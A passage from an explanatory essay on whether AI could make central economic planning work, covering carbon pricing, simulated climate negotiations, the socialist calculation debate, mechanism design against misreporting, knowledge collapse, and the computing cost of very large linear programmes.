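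The EU carbon price in 2024 was about $70. DICE-2023's best plan puts the social cost of carbon in 2025 at $59 in 2019 dollars, or roughly $72 after inflation. The match is partly luck, since the EU's negotiators were arguing about a cap, not trying to match DICE. Still, Europe's politicians, despite their delays, have reached a price for the sectors under the cap that an optimiser might have recommended, while most of the world is far from such a price.

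### Simulated climate negotiations

Researchers have begun to replace the single planner in these models with AI agents that represent separate countries. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that benefits its own country. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, RICE-N, and tests two forms of negotiation. In one, regions make deals in pairs. The other imitates a climate club, in which members use trade measures against countries that do too little. Compared with no negotiation, both reduced warming at a small cost in output and shared the cost of emissions cuts more fairly.

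Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, looked more closely at penalties. Their simulation has four identical countries and runs from 2016 to 2085. Each year, every country promises the others a certain effort on methane and asks for an effort in return. The countries accept or reject these offers, then decide what they will actually do. The researchers score each country by its climate damage plus the cost of its policies, so a lower score is better.

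When promises were not binding, the combined cost was between 88.2 and 89.5, compared with 87.1 if all four countries had made the same fixed effort. A small penalty for breaking a promise lowered the cost to between 85.1 and 85.9, although countries still broke 5 to 15 of their 69 commitments. With a medium penalty they broke none, and the cost was about the same as with a small one. With a high penalty, countries avoided ambitious promises, some accepted no deals, and the cost rose to between 85.7 and 88.5.

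Moll-Elsborg and colleagues ran each version only three times, and the high penalty did not lead to more warming than the others. They present the work as a proof of concept. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that such methods are sensitive to their settings and can settle on poor strategies without any sign of a problem. Real countries also differ in wealth, in the damage they face and in bargaining power.

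The simulation could still help negotiators notice that a harsh penalty may discourage countries from promising much. But the researchers only had to add the penalty to a country's score, whereas a real treaty would need members willing to impose it.

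## Getting knowledge to the centre

In the carbon-trading example, an optimiser could match the market's plan only if it had both firms' cost curves. The cement maker knows its own kilns better than any ministry, and it could get an easier target by overstating the cost of its cuts. DICE avoids this difficulty by treating the world as one economy that produces one good, but an optimiser that directed real farms and factories would need figures for each one.

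### Prices for machines and materials

Mises raised the oldest version of this problem in 1920. As Martinez explains in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, he was willing to assume that the planners were intelligent and wanted the best for everyone. His argument was about capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things. If the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. The planners can still list every production method that would work, but Mises thought they could not tell which methods were worth their cost.

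Suppose the farming valley could bring in water with a pump, which takes 3 tonnes of steel and 10 days of work, or with a canal, which takes 1 tonne of steel and 40 days. Both deliver the same amount. If a day's work costs 1 and a tonne of steel costs 10, the pump costs 40 and the canal 50. If steel costs 20, the pump costs 70 and the canal 60. The better choice depends on what else people could make with the steel, which an engineer cannot learn by studying pumps and canals.

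Kantorovich's shadow prices partly answer Mises. They measure what a scarce resource could achieve elsewhere, and a planner can compute them in an economy with no private owners. So if Mises meant that only a market can produce such a number, he was wrong. But to compute a shadow price for steel, the planner needs somebody to supply a list of the uses of steel, with the yield and weight of each.

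Some of Mises's followers would say that this reply misses his point. Saifedean Ammous, quoted in Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026), thinks the amount of knowledge is irrelevant. In his view, Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of workers, suppliers and customers because everyone involved has property rights, while a minister in a tiny socialist country could not plan at all. Gmeiner (2020) describes a similar, older disagreement. Leland Yeager thought a planned economy would be possible if someone could centralise the knowledge that prices contain, and Joseph Salerno replied that without private property people could not act freely in the first place. The Amazon example is good evidence that market prices help a large firm to plan, but much weaker evidence that computed prices could never do the same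 job.

### Lange's trial and error

In 1936 Lange proposed a way to find prices without the list. People would choose their jobs and buy consumer goods freely, but a planning board would set the prices of capital goods. Factory managers would use the cheapest method at the board's prices and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over.

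Suppose the board first prices tractors at 10. Farms order 80 and factories offer 50, so the board raises the price to 14. Farms now order only 60 and factories offer 70. The board then tries 13, and farms order 65 and factories offer 65. The board has matched supply to demand without asking factories what their costs are or farms why they want tractors.

The economist Craig Pirrong's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* (Streetwise Professor) traces the procedure to Léon Walras, who explained markets by imagining an auctioneer calling out prices until supply matched demand. Lange and Lerner gave the auctioneer's job to the state.

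Lange's scheme is better than its reputation, since it relies on how people respond to prices instead of what they report. It works less well when conditions change before the board has finished adjusting prices, or when a single category such as "tractors" covers hundreds of models for different soils. It also relies on managers to find the cheapest method. A manager who makes little effort to do so will have high costs, which the board cannot distinguish from unavoidable ones.

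Lange later thought that computers would make this trial and error unnecessary. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", a phrase quoted in Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities for much the same purpose, and the CIA was worried enough to set up a taskforce.

### What Hayek thought a planner could not learn

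Hayek's 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was mainly a reply to Lange and Lerner. He thought they had avoided the hard part by assuming the data were already in hand. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about particular times and places. A shipper knows which lorries are travelling half empty this week, and a merchant knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage.

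Prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. Acemoglu (2023) reads the essay as a case for decentralisation more broadly, since Hayek wanted decisions left to people familiar with the circumstances.

Hayek's argument combines several difficulties, and AI affects them very differently. One is that data exist but are scattered. Every shop in a country may have an accurate record of its stock, but the records are on thousands of separate computers. To gather these records, a planner needs only connections, common formats and permission. Modern technology helps most with this difficulty.

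Another is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words or data. An experienced farmer may judge from the feel of the soil when a field needs water but be unable to write down the rule. This used to mean the decision had to stay with the farmer. That is less certain now, because a machine can learn from thousands of examples of farmers' decisions without anyone stating a rule. But it can learn only from what instruments recorded, and they may have missed what the farmer was responding to.

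The hardest problem is that some facts do not exist until people choose or invent something. According to Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), Soviet planners for 1981 to 1985 scheduled mass production of cheap tinned seaweed, which hardly anyone wanted, and the pyramids of unsold tins became a symbol of planning's failure. Better records of past purchases might have warned the planners. Such records would have been less help with the iPhone, an example from *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column by the Dutch pension investor APG. Consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, and the size of the demand became clear only after Apple had offered it. Apple did not know the demand beforehand either, but it could act on a guess that others thought mistaken, and its rivals could act on the opposite guess.

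At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. In a July 2026 statement that cited him, it described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and said that a centralised intelligence would have the same trouble collecting it as a central planner (Wall Street Journal, quoted in DBx 2026).

### A headquarters and two managers

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful argument on the other side in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They accept that Hayek's reasoning held in his own time, and ask what happens if AI makes local knowledge easy to move.

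The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. All three can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Who owns the cafés affects how much effort each party puts in, because an owner keeps the café if they fall out and can therefore bargain for a larger share of what the effort produces.

The outcome depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share (between 0 and 1) of the effort's value that a manager would still produce without headquarters.

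The parties divide the profits using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add if the parties joined in random order. A manager joins last a third of the time, and second, right after headquarters, a sixth of the time. In the remaining half of cases, the manager joins before headquarters and can only work alone, because the managers cannot cooperate without headquarters.

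Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds 12 when the manager and headquarters run one café together, with α at 0.5 and λ at 2. If the manager arrives last, all the cafés are available whoever owns them, so that case does not affect the comparison. In the other cases, a manager who owns a café earns a sixth of 12 plus half of 6, or 5. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager earns a sixth of 24, or 4, and has nothing to work with when alone. Managers therefore try harder as owners. If λ, the coordination gain, were 3, they would earn a sixth of 36, or 6, when headquarters owned both cafés, and would try harder under that arrangement.

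The two arrangements give managers equal incentives when λ is 2.5, which is 1 + 3 × 0.5. In general, central ownership produces a larger total surplus whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It can also do so when λ is below that threshold, because headquarters makes more effort when it owns the cafés.

Suppose instead, as in Hayek's case, that a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot pass on. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, it cannot run one while it is working with the other's manager, so the coordination gain disappears. The manager's hour now earns a sixth of 12, or 2, under central ownership and still earns 5 under local ownership. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way. So the managers should own the cafés, however valuable coordination would have been.

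If AI can turn the managers' knowledge into data, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, and the earlier condition applies again. Centralisation then becomes possible, but it is not always better. In the example with a coordination gain of 2, the threshold is 2.5, so we cannot use the condition to determine which arrangement is better.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also limit how many sites headquarters can handle at once. With ten sites and α at 0.5, the coordination gain has to exceed about 3.2 if headquarters can handle five sites, but only about 1.6 if it can handle all ten. An AI system that can read more reports in the same time therefore makes centralisation easier to justify, even if it has no new information about any single café.

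They expect AI to move knowledge to the centre by reading old paper records, learning working habits from recordings of skilled staff, and finding patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper had noticed. Managers at Walmart's headquarters may now know more about a customer's loyalty to one flavour of ice cream than the local shopkeeper does.

Some decisions would stay local for reasons that AI may not remove. Rare situations leave little data to learn from. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to steer itself. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that these cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

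### Cookie shops, supermarkets and Goldfarb's reply

Their clearest evidence is older than today's AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to give away samples. Its co-founder said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". In 1987 Walmart began to connect every store to headquarters by satellite. Central managers then decided what each store would stock and how much.

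Broader figures show the same trend. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. The share of retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. Across industries, firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger.

These figures measure market share, though, and a large firm can leave many decisions to its branches. Big chains also grew for other reasons, including cheaper bulk buying and private equity firms buying up small businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe one recent AI experiment, and it is modest. In 2025, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, and it lost money and made some absurdly bad decisions. Newer models would probably do better.

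In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move decisions away from the centre. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while the branches follow a manual. If AI can copy that expertise, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that their reasoning can also support decentralisation, but they expect the need for coordination to favour the centre where sites depend heavily on one another.

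Goldfarb adds that AI lets individuals do work that used to require whole departments. In one experiment, people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams working without it. Generative AI has also spread quickly, with 40 per cent of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024. Companies such as Shopify already supply small sellers with payments, logistics and analysis while leaving the business decisions to them.

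He also doubts that a model of one firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. This objection seems right, because the chain in the model can look up the price of an oven, and everyone in it measures success in money. A planner for the whole economy would have to replace those prices and agree on a goal. The model is much better evidence that firms may become larger and more centralised than it is evidence that one body could run an entire economy.

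### When people have reasons to lie

The model also leaves out a practical problem. Knowledge that can travel to headquarters may be false when it arrives.

Suppose the valley's cotton growers tell the planner that a unit of cotton needs 2 units of water, when it really needs 3. The optimiser then produces a plan for 40 units of grain and 40 of cotton, with a score of 200 instead of 180. The plan uses exactly 120 units of water by the optimiser's figures, but would actually need 160.

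The algorithm has made no mistake, and a faster one would return the same plan. If the planner responds to the shortage by cutting everyone's water by a quarter, the valley harvests 30 grain and 30 cotton, worth 150. The cotton growers still gain, because a plan based on honest reports would have given them only 20 units. In a market they would have had nobody to mislead, and a farmer who bought 2 units of water for each unit of cotton would have lost the crop.

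Soviet managers faced these incentives every year. They earned bonuses for meeting the plan, and planners usually set the next target a little above the last result, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory could make 120 machines but its manager had admitted to only 100. He could make 102, earn his bonus and face a target of about 102 the next year. Making 120 would raise that target to 120, and one breakdown could then lose him the bonus. Joseph Berliner, an American economist, described concealing spare capacity as a normal part of a manager's job in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés.

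Managers also asked for more materials than they needed. Planners knew this and cut the requests, so honest managers got less than they needed. If a ministry cut every request by a fifth, a manager who needed 100 tonnes of steel had to ask for 125.

In the 1970s Soviet planners tried a cleverer bonus, in which managers proposed their own targets. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1976. Suppose a manager earned 2 roubles for each unit in the target and 1 for each unit above it, and lost 3 for each unit of shortfall. A factory able to make 120 units would earn him 240 roubles with a target of 120, 220 with a target of 100, and 230 with a target of 130. The honest target is best, at least for one year. But if planners used that target to set harsher terms for the next year, the manager again had a reason to understate what the factory could make.

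Meters and satellites would make some of these lies harder to sustain. A water meter would expose the cotton growers within a season. Spare capacity is harder to detect because there is no activity for a sensor to record.

### Making honesty pay

Economists have designed rules under which people do best by telling the truth. The simplest is an auction that William Vickrey described in 1961. Suppose three farmers want a spare tank of water, worth 10 to one, 7 to another and 4 to the third. Each submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

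If all three are honest, the first farmer wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 would not have lowered the price, and bidding 6 would have lost the tank. The farmer who values the water at 7 could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 and lose 3. Nobody gains by lying, because a farmer's own bid decides only whether they win, and the other bids set the price. The farmers also don't have to explain their bids. One of them may bid 10 on a hunch about the soil, and that hunch still affects who gets the water.

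The winner's payment of 7 is the value the next farmer lost by not getting the tank. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea to much larger decisions in the early 1970s. Everyone could report what they valued to an optimiser, which would compute the best plan and charge each person for the loss their presence caused everyone else. This is probably the best answer advocates of central optimisation have to the problem of lying.

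The method depends on payments. A farmer with only 5 in cash cannot bid 10, however badly the field needs water, so the auction, like a market, gives more weight to the needs of people with more money.

Its budget may not balance either. Suppose a flood wall costs 10 and is worth 8 to one town and 7 to another, so they should build it. To keep both honest, the rule charges each town only the part of the cost that the other town's value does not cover. The first pays 3 and the second 2, so someone else has to pay the remaining 5. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no rule of this general kind can always choose the best plan, make honesty each participant's best strategy and balance its budget.

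Groups can cheat even when individuals cannot. If the two towns agree that each will claim the wall is worth 10 to it, neither pays anything. In the water auction, the farmer who values the tank at 7 could agree to stay away. The winner would then pay 4, and the two could share the saving of 3.

Many public decisions don't involve payments. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, without payments, very few rules prevent voters from gaining by lying about their preferences. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order. If no voter can ever gain by misstating a preference, the rule must make one voter a dictator.

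The valley's hundred voters show why people may be tempted to misstate their preferences. When the plan with the most first choices won, all grain won with 45 votes. The 25 people who favoured 60 grain and 20 cotton liked that result least. If they had voted for 70 grain and 10 cotton instead, that plan would have won by 55 to 45.

These voters can avoid the problem because their preferences meet the conditions that rule out majority cycles. The valley can order the voters by how much cotton they want and adopt the middle voter's choice, which is 10 cotton. No voter can move the result closer to their own favourite by lying. But preferences about plans for a whole economy are unlikely to meet those conditions. An AI that inferred preferences from behaviour would soon face the same problem, because people who knew about it could change their behaviour. For example, if the optimiser allotted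 water according to past use, farmers would have a reason to use more than they need.

### The argument returns in 2026

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the Financial Times, argued that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reprints his opening, where he suggests that people who expect AI to bring only a more intense capitalism may lack imagination. Pirrong quotes a bolder sentence, in which Sandbu raises the prospect of "transcending price information altogether". Sandbu thinks AI might be better at predicting what people want and can produce than market prices are at summarising it.

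A similar discussion was under way in China. Vesti.ru, citing The Economist, reported that Chinese economists, some with links to state planning, think advanced AI could end the kind of shortages that Soviet planners never overcame. Kommersant's *Коммунизм на открытом коде* ("Communism on open-source code") adds that AI would track purchases and stocks in real time and decide what to produce. Both are Russian summaries of an English article, so they are weak evidence of what any particular economist proposed. Not all Chinese economists agree, and Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI greatly strengthens the case for certain kinds of planning but maintains that Hayek's argument still holds.

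In a scathing reply to Sandbu, Pirrong says he thinks even an enormous collection of data would hold only a small part of what people use when they make decisions. He says an AI might guess which car he would like, but not how he would trade leisure against income, a preference that may change from day to day. On the supply side, machines break and workers discover better ways to use them. Firms already struggle to find out what their own employees know, and he sees no reason why a larger body would find it easier.

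His best point is that an AI that learns what things are worth from millions of market transactions would lose that source of data if it took over allocating resources, because the transactions would stop. Valentin Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, makes the same objection more generally. He argues that preferences and costs can't simply be collected, because people discover and reveal them by trading. He also has a separate objection, that the calculation would take impossibly long.

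This objection is strongest against a planner who abolishes every market. A planner who kept consumer markets, as Lange wanted, would still see what people bought at each price, but would lose the prices that firms pay one another for machines, materials and whole companies, which are the prices Mises had in mind.

The APG column raises the question of who would decide which new ideas to test and when to abandon those that fail. An AI planner could run a great many experiments, but if one body judges all of them, an inventor it turns down cannot seek support elsewhere. The planner could reduce this risk by funding rival teams with their own budgets, but it would give up some of its control.

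Lynne Kiesling makes a more philosophical argument in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, which came out of a workshop and was not a reply to Sandbu. She distinguishes computation, which is working with data, from economic calculation, which is judging one use of a resource against the other uses given up for it. That judgement depends on what people value, and people have to supply those values to a machine. Kiesling therefore concludes that AI cannot perform economic calculation without human input. She draws on Boettke and Rosolino Candela (2023), who argue that better computing cannot replace competitive discovery. A moderate planner could accept her conclusion, since Lange's scheme and Vickrey's auction both depend on human input.

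The critics' case is also weaker for some of the resources that matter most globally. No market price reflects the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, because the people harmed are not party to any sale. Someone at the centre has to estimate it, using knowledge that is mostly scientific and easy to share. Knowledge of what it costs to cut emissions, by contrast, is scattered among millions of firms and households, which may not know their own costs until they try. This favours setting the emissions cap publicly and leaving firms and households to find the cuts.

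### If people stop learning

All of these arguments assume that people will keep acquiring knowledge, whoever uses it. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar have built a model in which AI makes this less likely. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises it.

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge as well as facts about the individual case. An investor has to understand how shares and bonds work and how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both together, and some of what they learn adds to shared knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own software, but if she posts the solution online, it helps strangers for years.

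AI advice on individual cases makes that effort less worthwhile. If an assistant fixes the bug, the programmer has no reason to investigate it and no solution to post. Each person is better off today, but the common stock of knowledge grows more slowly. General knowledge also goes out of date, so a community has to keep learning just to maintain it. If the stock falls below a certain threshold, people find learning so unrewarding that it shrinks further, and the researchers call the end point knowledge collapse. Even tailored advice is then of little use, because nobody has the background to apply it.

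Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than highly accurate AI. One policy that follows from the model is to suspend AI advice until public knowledge recovers, then cap the AI's accuracy permanently. It would be strange to ask a hospital to limit accuracy in this way. In the model, good public forums and larger, better-connected communities also lower the risk, and promoting them seems much easier to defend.

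This result is theoretical, and the evidence so far is only suggestive, mainly a fall in activity on sites such as Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. The model also allows for AI that produces new knowledge, which makes collapse less likely, but public knowledge still erodes unless AI's contribution is very large. AI systems have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, so their contribution may be large in some disciplines. It will probably be smaller for the facts Hayek cared about, such as the state of one farm field or one machine.

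A central optimiser would be more exposed to this problem than a market whose participants use AI. Farmers who only carry out a plan have little reason to experiment with seeds or watering times, so the optimiser would stop getting the experimental results it relies on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly worry that managers who lose control of their sites will stop investing in their own skills.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

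AI could also carry knowledge between people without sending it to a centre. New Left Review discusses a book that predicts "data-rich markets", in which people find and deal with one another directly and detailed data do much of what prices do now. Software agents could extend this by negotiating for their owners.

Growing cotton polluted the lake and killed fish worth 30, while switching to grain would have cost the farmers only 20. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if bargaining is easy, the fishers can offer the farmers a sum between 20 and 30 to switch. Both sides then gain, and no planner has to know what the fish or the cotton are worth.

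Bargaining is rarely that easy. If 300 fishers each lose 0.1, the time they would spend in meetings is worth more than the fish they lose. Agents that negotiated in seconds at almost no cost could remove that obstacle, and people might then reach deals that used to need a government.

Easier bargaining would not remove the other obstacles. Each fisher's agent could refuse to contribute and leave the rest to pay, and if more than 100 refused, the others' losses would be too small to justify paying 20. Agents could also exaggerate or bluff, since each works for one side. They might misjudge what their owners want, as the agents on the Habermolt website may have done.

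The agents would also need to know, before they started, who was entitled to what. If the farmers have a right to pollute, the fishers must pay them at least 20 to stop polluting. If the fishers have a right to clean water, the farmers must stop or pay 30 for the damage. In both cases the valleys end up growing only grain, but a different group bears the cost, and someone other than the agents has to decide which group that is.

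## Computing the plan

Even if everyone accepts the planners' weights and every farm and factory sends in accurate figures, the planners still have to compute the plan. With two crops this took a few lines of arithmetic, but a national economy has millions of products, and some critics think no computer could finish in a useful time.

### A thousand years for one plan

The best-known estimate comes from *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Shalizi starts with Alec Nove's figure of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet economy of 1983. Planners also have to specify where each product is, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand locations, which Shalizi thinks is very low, they have 12 billion quantities to choose.

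The fastest general algorithms he knew of were interior-point methods. Their best guarantee is that the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to (*m* + *n*)¹·⁵ × *n*², where *n* is the number of quantities and *m* the number of constraints. If *m* and *n* grow in proportion, the work grows as the 3.5th power of the problem's size. A problem a thousand times larger then takes 1,000³·⁵, or about 30 billion, times as much work.

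In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Even if this took only one second, as Shalizi generously assumed, the full plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. He estimated that computers, improving at their usual rate, would need another half century to become 30 billion times faster.

A rougher plan would not take much less time, because the work depends on the accuracy only through its logarithm. If the planners accepted an error of one part in a hundred instead of one in a million, the formula would still give more than 300 years.

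But the formula is an upper bound. It covers the hardest linear programmes of a given size, and Shalizi says that the one for an economy might have special structure that makes it easier to solve. The most helpful structure would be a division into independent parts, but he doubts that an economy has one, since every industry competes for the same workers. Planners could ignore such links and give each part to a separate computer. Each computer would then be much like a firm, and their plans would fail to match in much the same way as firms' plans do in a market.

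### Tables that are mostly empty

Another useful feature of economies is that each product uses few others directly. For 12 million products, a table of how much of each goes into every other has 144 trillion entries. Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, expects a typical product to have hundreds of direct inputs, not millions. If each product has 100 inputs, only 1.2 billion entries, or one in 120,000, are above zero, and a program can skip the rest.

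Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for equipment. The planners want 100 tonnes of steel for other uses. They need 50 tonnes of coal to make it, which takes 5 more tonnes of steel, which takes 2.5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. Each round adds a twentieth as much as the one before, so the totals soon settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal. For 12 million products, each round would take little more than a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

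Cockshott's own algorithm also allows for limited stocks of machines and materials. It starts by dividing these stocks among industries at random. It then finds the input that each industry would run out of first, and takes back any other stocks the industry can't use without it. It gives these to the industries furthest below their targets, cuts back those furthest above, and repeats. The number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of products. Cockshott estimated 10 to 100 billion steps for a million products, which would have taken less than a minute on the fastest computers of the 1980s.

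When he tested the algorithm on randomly generated economies, it left some resources idle. It may have been getting stuck at plans that no small change could improve, so he added random disturbances to help it escape them. Planners also have to supply the targets, and the algorithm gives no proof of how close its plan is to the best one. His results are good evidence that planners could quickly compute a plan whose parts fit together, which took Gosplan months by hand. They do not refute Shalizi, who was asking about the best plan.

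### Ten quintillion years or five minutes

Boboc argued in 2026 that central planning would take impossibly long, repeating an estimate that Lucas Engelhardt published in 2013. Engelhardt imagined planners dividing 80,000 goods among 6 billion people to maximise their total utility. They would have to choose 480 trillion quantities, which he thought would take the world's leading supercomputers about 10.5 quintillion years. Boboc adds that computers ten billion times faster would still need a billion years.

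Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, accepts Engelhardt's arithmetic but shows that it is based on the wrong algorithm. Engelhardt's planners use Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations in which the number of steps grows as the cube of the number of unknowns. The method doesn't apply here because the amount of a good that someone receives cannot be negative, and it cannot handle limits of that kind.

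A much simpler method moves each good from people who would gain less from a little more of it to people who would gain more. Suppose two families share 12 sacks of grain. An extra sack is worth 10 − *q* to the first family and 6 − *q* to the second, where *q* is the number of sacks the family already has. If each has 6 sacks, another is worth 4 to the first family and nothing to the second, an average of 2. Moving two sacks from the second family to the first leaves them with 4 and 8, and another sack is then worth 2 to both, so the method finds the best division in one step.

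Cottrell's program did this for 10,000 goods and 10,000 consumers in about a minute on one core of a desktop computer. It needed only three or four rounds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of quantities. Engelhardt's problem is about 5 million times larger, but the supercomputers he assumed are about a million times faster than one core, so Cottrell expects it to take about five minutes. This extrapolation leaves out practical problems such as storage. The 480 trillion quantities alone would fill nearly 4 million gigabytes.

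Engelhardt's figure should therefore no longer be used in the debate, but Cottrell's five minutes is not an estimate of the time needed to plan an economy. The problem leaves out production and assumes that one person's enjoyment of coffee never depends on how much tea they have, so it splits into 80,000 separate problems. Engelhardt meant it as an easy case, to show that a full plan must be harder. Cottrell defeats that argument without showing that a full plan is easy. He also thinks the problem is unrealistic, since almost all socialists would let people choose consumer goods in some kind of market.

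### How a first-order solver works

Since 2012, researchers have developed much better ways to solve very large linear programmes. Interior-point methods take few steps, but each step involves a huge set of simultaneous equations, which can use up a computer's memory. First-order methods take many more steps, but each requires far less computation because it mostly consists of multiplying the non-zero entries of a table by a list of numbers. *PDLP* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of this kind that Google distributes for free.

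PDLP adjusts a plan and a set of prices together. In the farming valley, it might start with 40 units of grain, 20 of cotton, and a price of 1 for both water and land. One round then goes as follows:

1. **Adjust the plan.** At these prices grain breaks even, so it stays at 40, while cotton loses 1 a unit. If the solver changes a crop by 10 units for every 1 of profit or loss, cotton falls to 10.
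2. **Look ahead.** The solver projects the same change once more, to 40 grain and no cotton. Without this step, the plan and the prices could go round in circles.
3. **Adjust the prices.** The projected plan leaves 80 units of water and 40 of land unused. If the solver lowers a price by 0.008 for each unused unit, water falls to 0.36 and land to 0.68.

Both crops are profitable at the new prices, so the next round raises grain to 49.6 and cotton to 22.4. With steps of this size, repeated rounds provably converge to the best plan, 60 grain and 20 cotton, and to the shadow prices of 0.5 and 1.5. The procedure is much like Lange's trial and error, but the trials are only calculations, so wrong prices along the way don't cause lost harvests.

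The solver can also use the prices to check how good a plan is. Suppose water is priced at 0.6 and land at 1.5. At these prices, neither crop makes a profit, so no plan can score more than the total value of the valley's water and land, which is 120 × 0.6 + 80 × 1.5 = 192. A plan that scores 178 is therefore at most 14 points below the best. The difference between the score and this limit is called the gap, and it shrinks to zero at the shadow prices.

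PDLP also rescales the figures, adjusts its step size as it runs, and sometimes restarts from an average of recent plans. The most important recent addition is feasibility polishing. Once the gap is small enough, the solver temporarily drops the objective and searches for a nearby plan that satisfies the constraints almost exactly, which is often much faster than continuing to search for the best plan.

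Small violations of the constraints can cause large errors in cost. Applegate and colleagues describe a problem based on the Irish electricity grid, for which another first-order solver returned a plan in 40 seconds. The plan broke the constraints only slightly and seemed to cost 2.21 million, but the cheapest plan that met them cost 2.56 million, so the solver's figure was more than 13 per cent too low.

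### Eleven very large problems

Applegate and colleagues tested PDLP on eleven problems, including shipping networks, a large retailer's supply chain and the search for heat sources in a material. They gave the solver six days for each problem on one machine. It had to satisfy every constraint to about one part in a hundred million and reach a gap of 1 per cent between the plan's score and the upper limit on any plan's score. Their formula divides the difference by the sum of the two, so a plan could meet this target while scoring about 2 per cent below the best.

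PDLP solved eight of the eleven, with gaps of 0.33 per cent or less, but only two without polishing. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, solved four using three older methods, though its accuracy target was much stricter. Its interior-point method ran out of memory on eight. But PDLP failed on a production problem that Gurobi solved in under six hours, and took 19 hours on the supply chain problem, which Gurobi solved in two and a half.

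PDLP took 21 hours to solve the largest problem, which has 1.185 billion quantities. In September 2026, *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reported solving it to the same accuracy in 9.9 minutes, using eight graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Loading the data and writing out the answer brought the total to 15.6 minutes, not counting the time to prepare the input files.

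Their program, ShardLP, builds on *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which divided the table among several GPUs but still needed one machine to read the whole problem and assemble the whole answer. ShardLP keeps both the problem and the answer divided while it solves, so no single machine needs enough memory for everything.

| Problem | Quantities | Constraints | GPUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
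| Retailer's supply chain | 201 million | 2.2 million | 1 | 2.7 minutes |
| Tour of 100 million stars (lower limit on length) | 1.185 billion | 163 million | 8 | 9.9 minutes |
| Flows from factories to shops | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 76 | 32 minutes |
| Heat sources, easy version | 32 million | 16 million | 8 | 8 hours |
| Heat sources, hard version | 32 million | 16 million | – | not solved |

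Adding GPUs doesn't always speed up the computation, because the GPUs have to exchange results. The same number of rounds on one of the shipping problems took 107 seconds on one GPU and 113 on four. ShardLP can sometimes reduce these exchanges by skipping any GPU that holds no figures for a particular constraint, which helps most when the table is mostly empty.

### What this does to the thousand years

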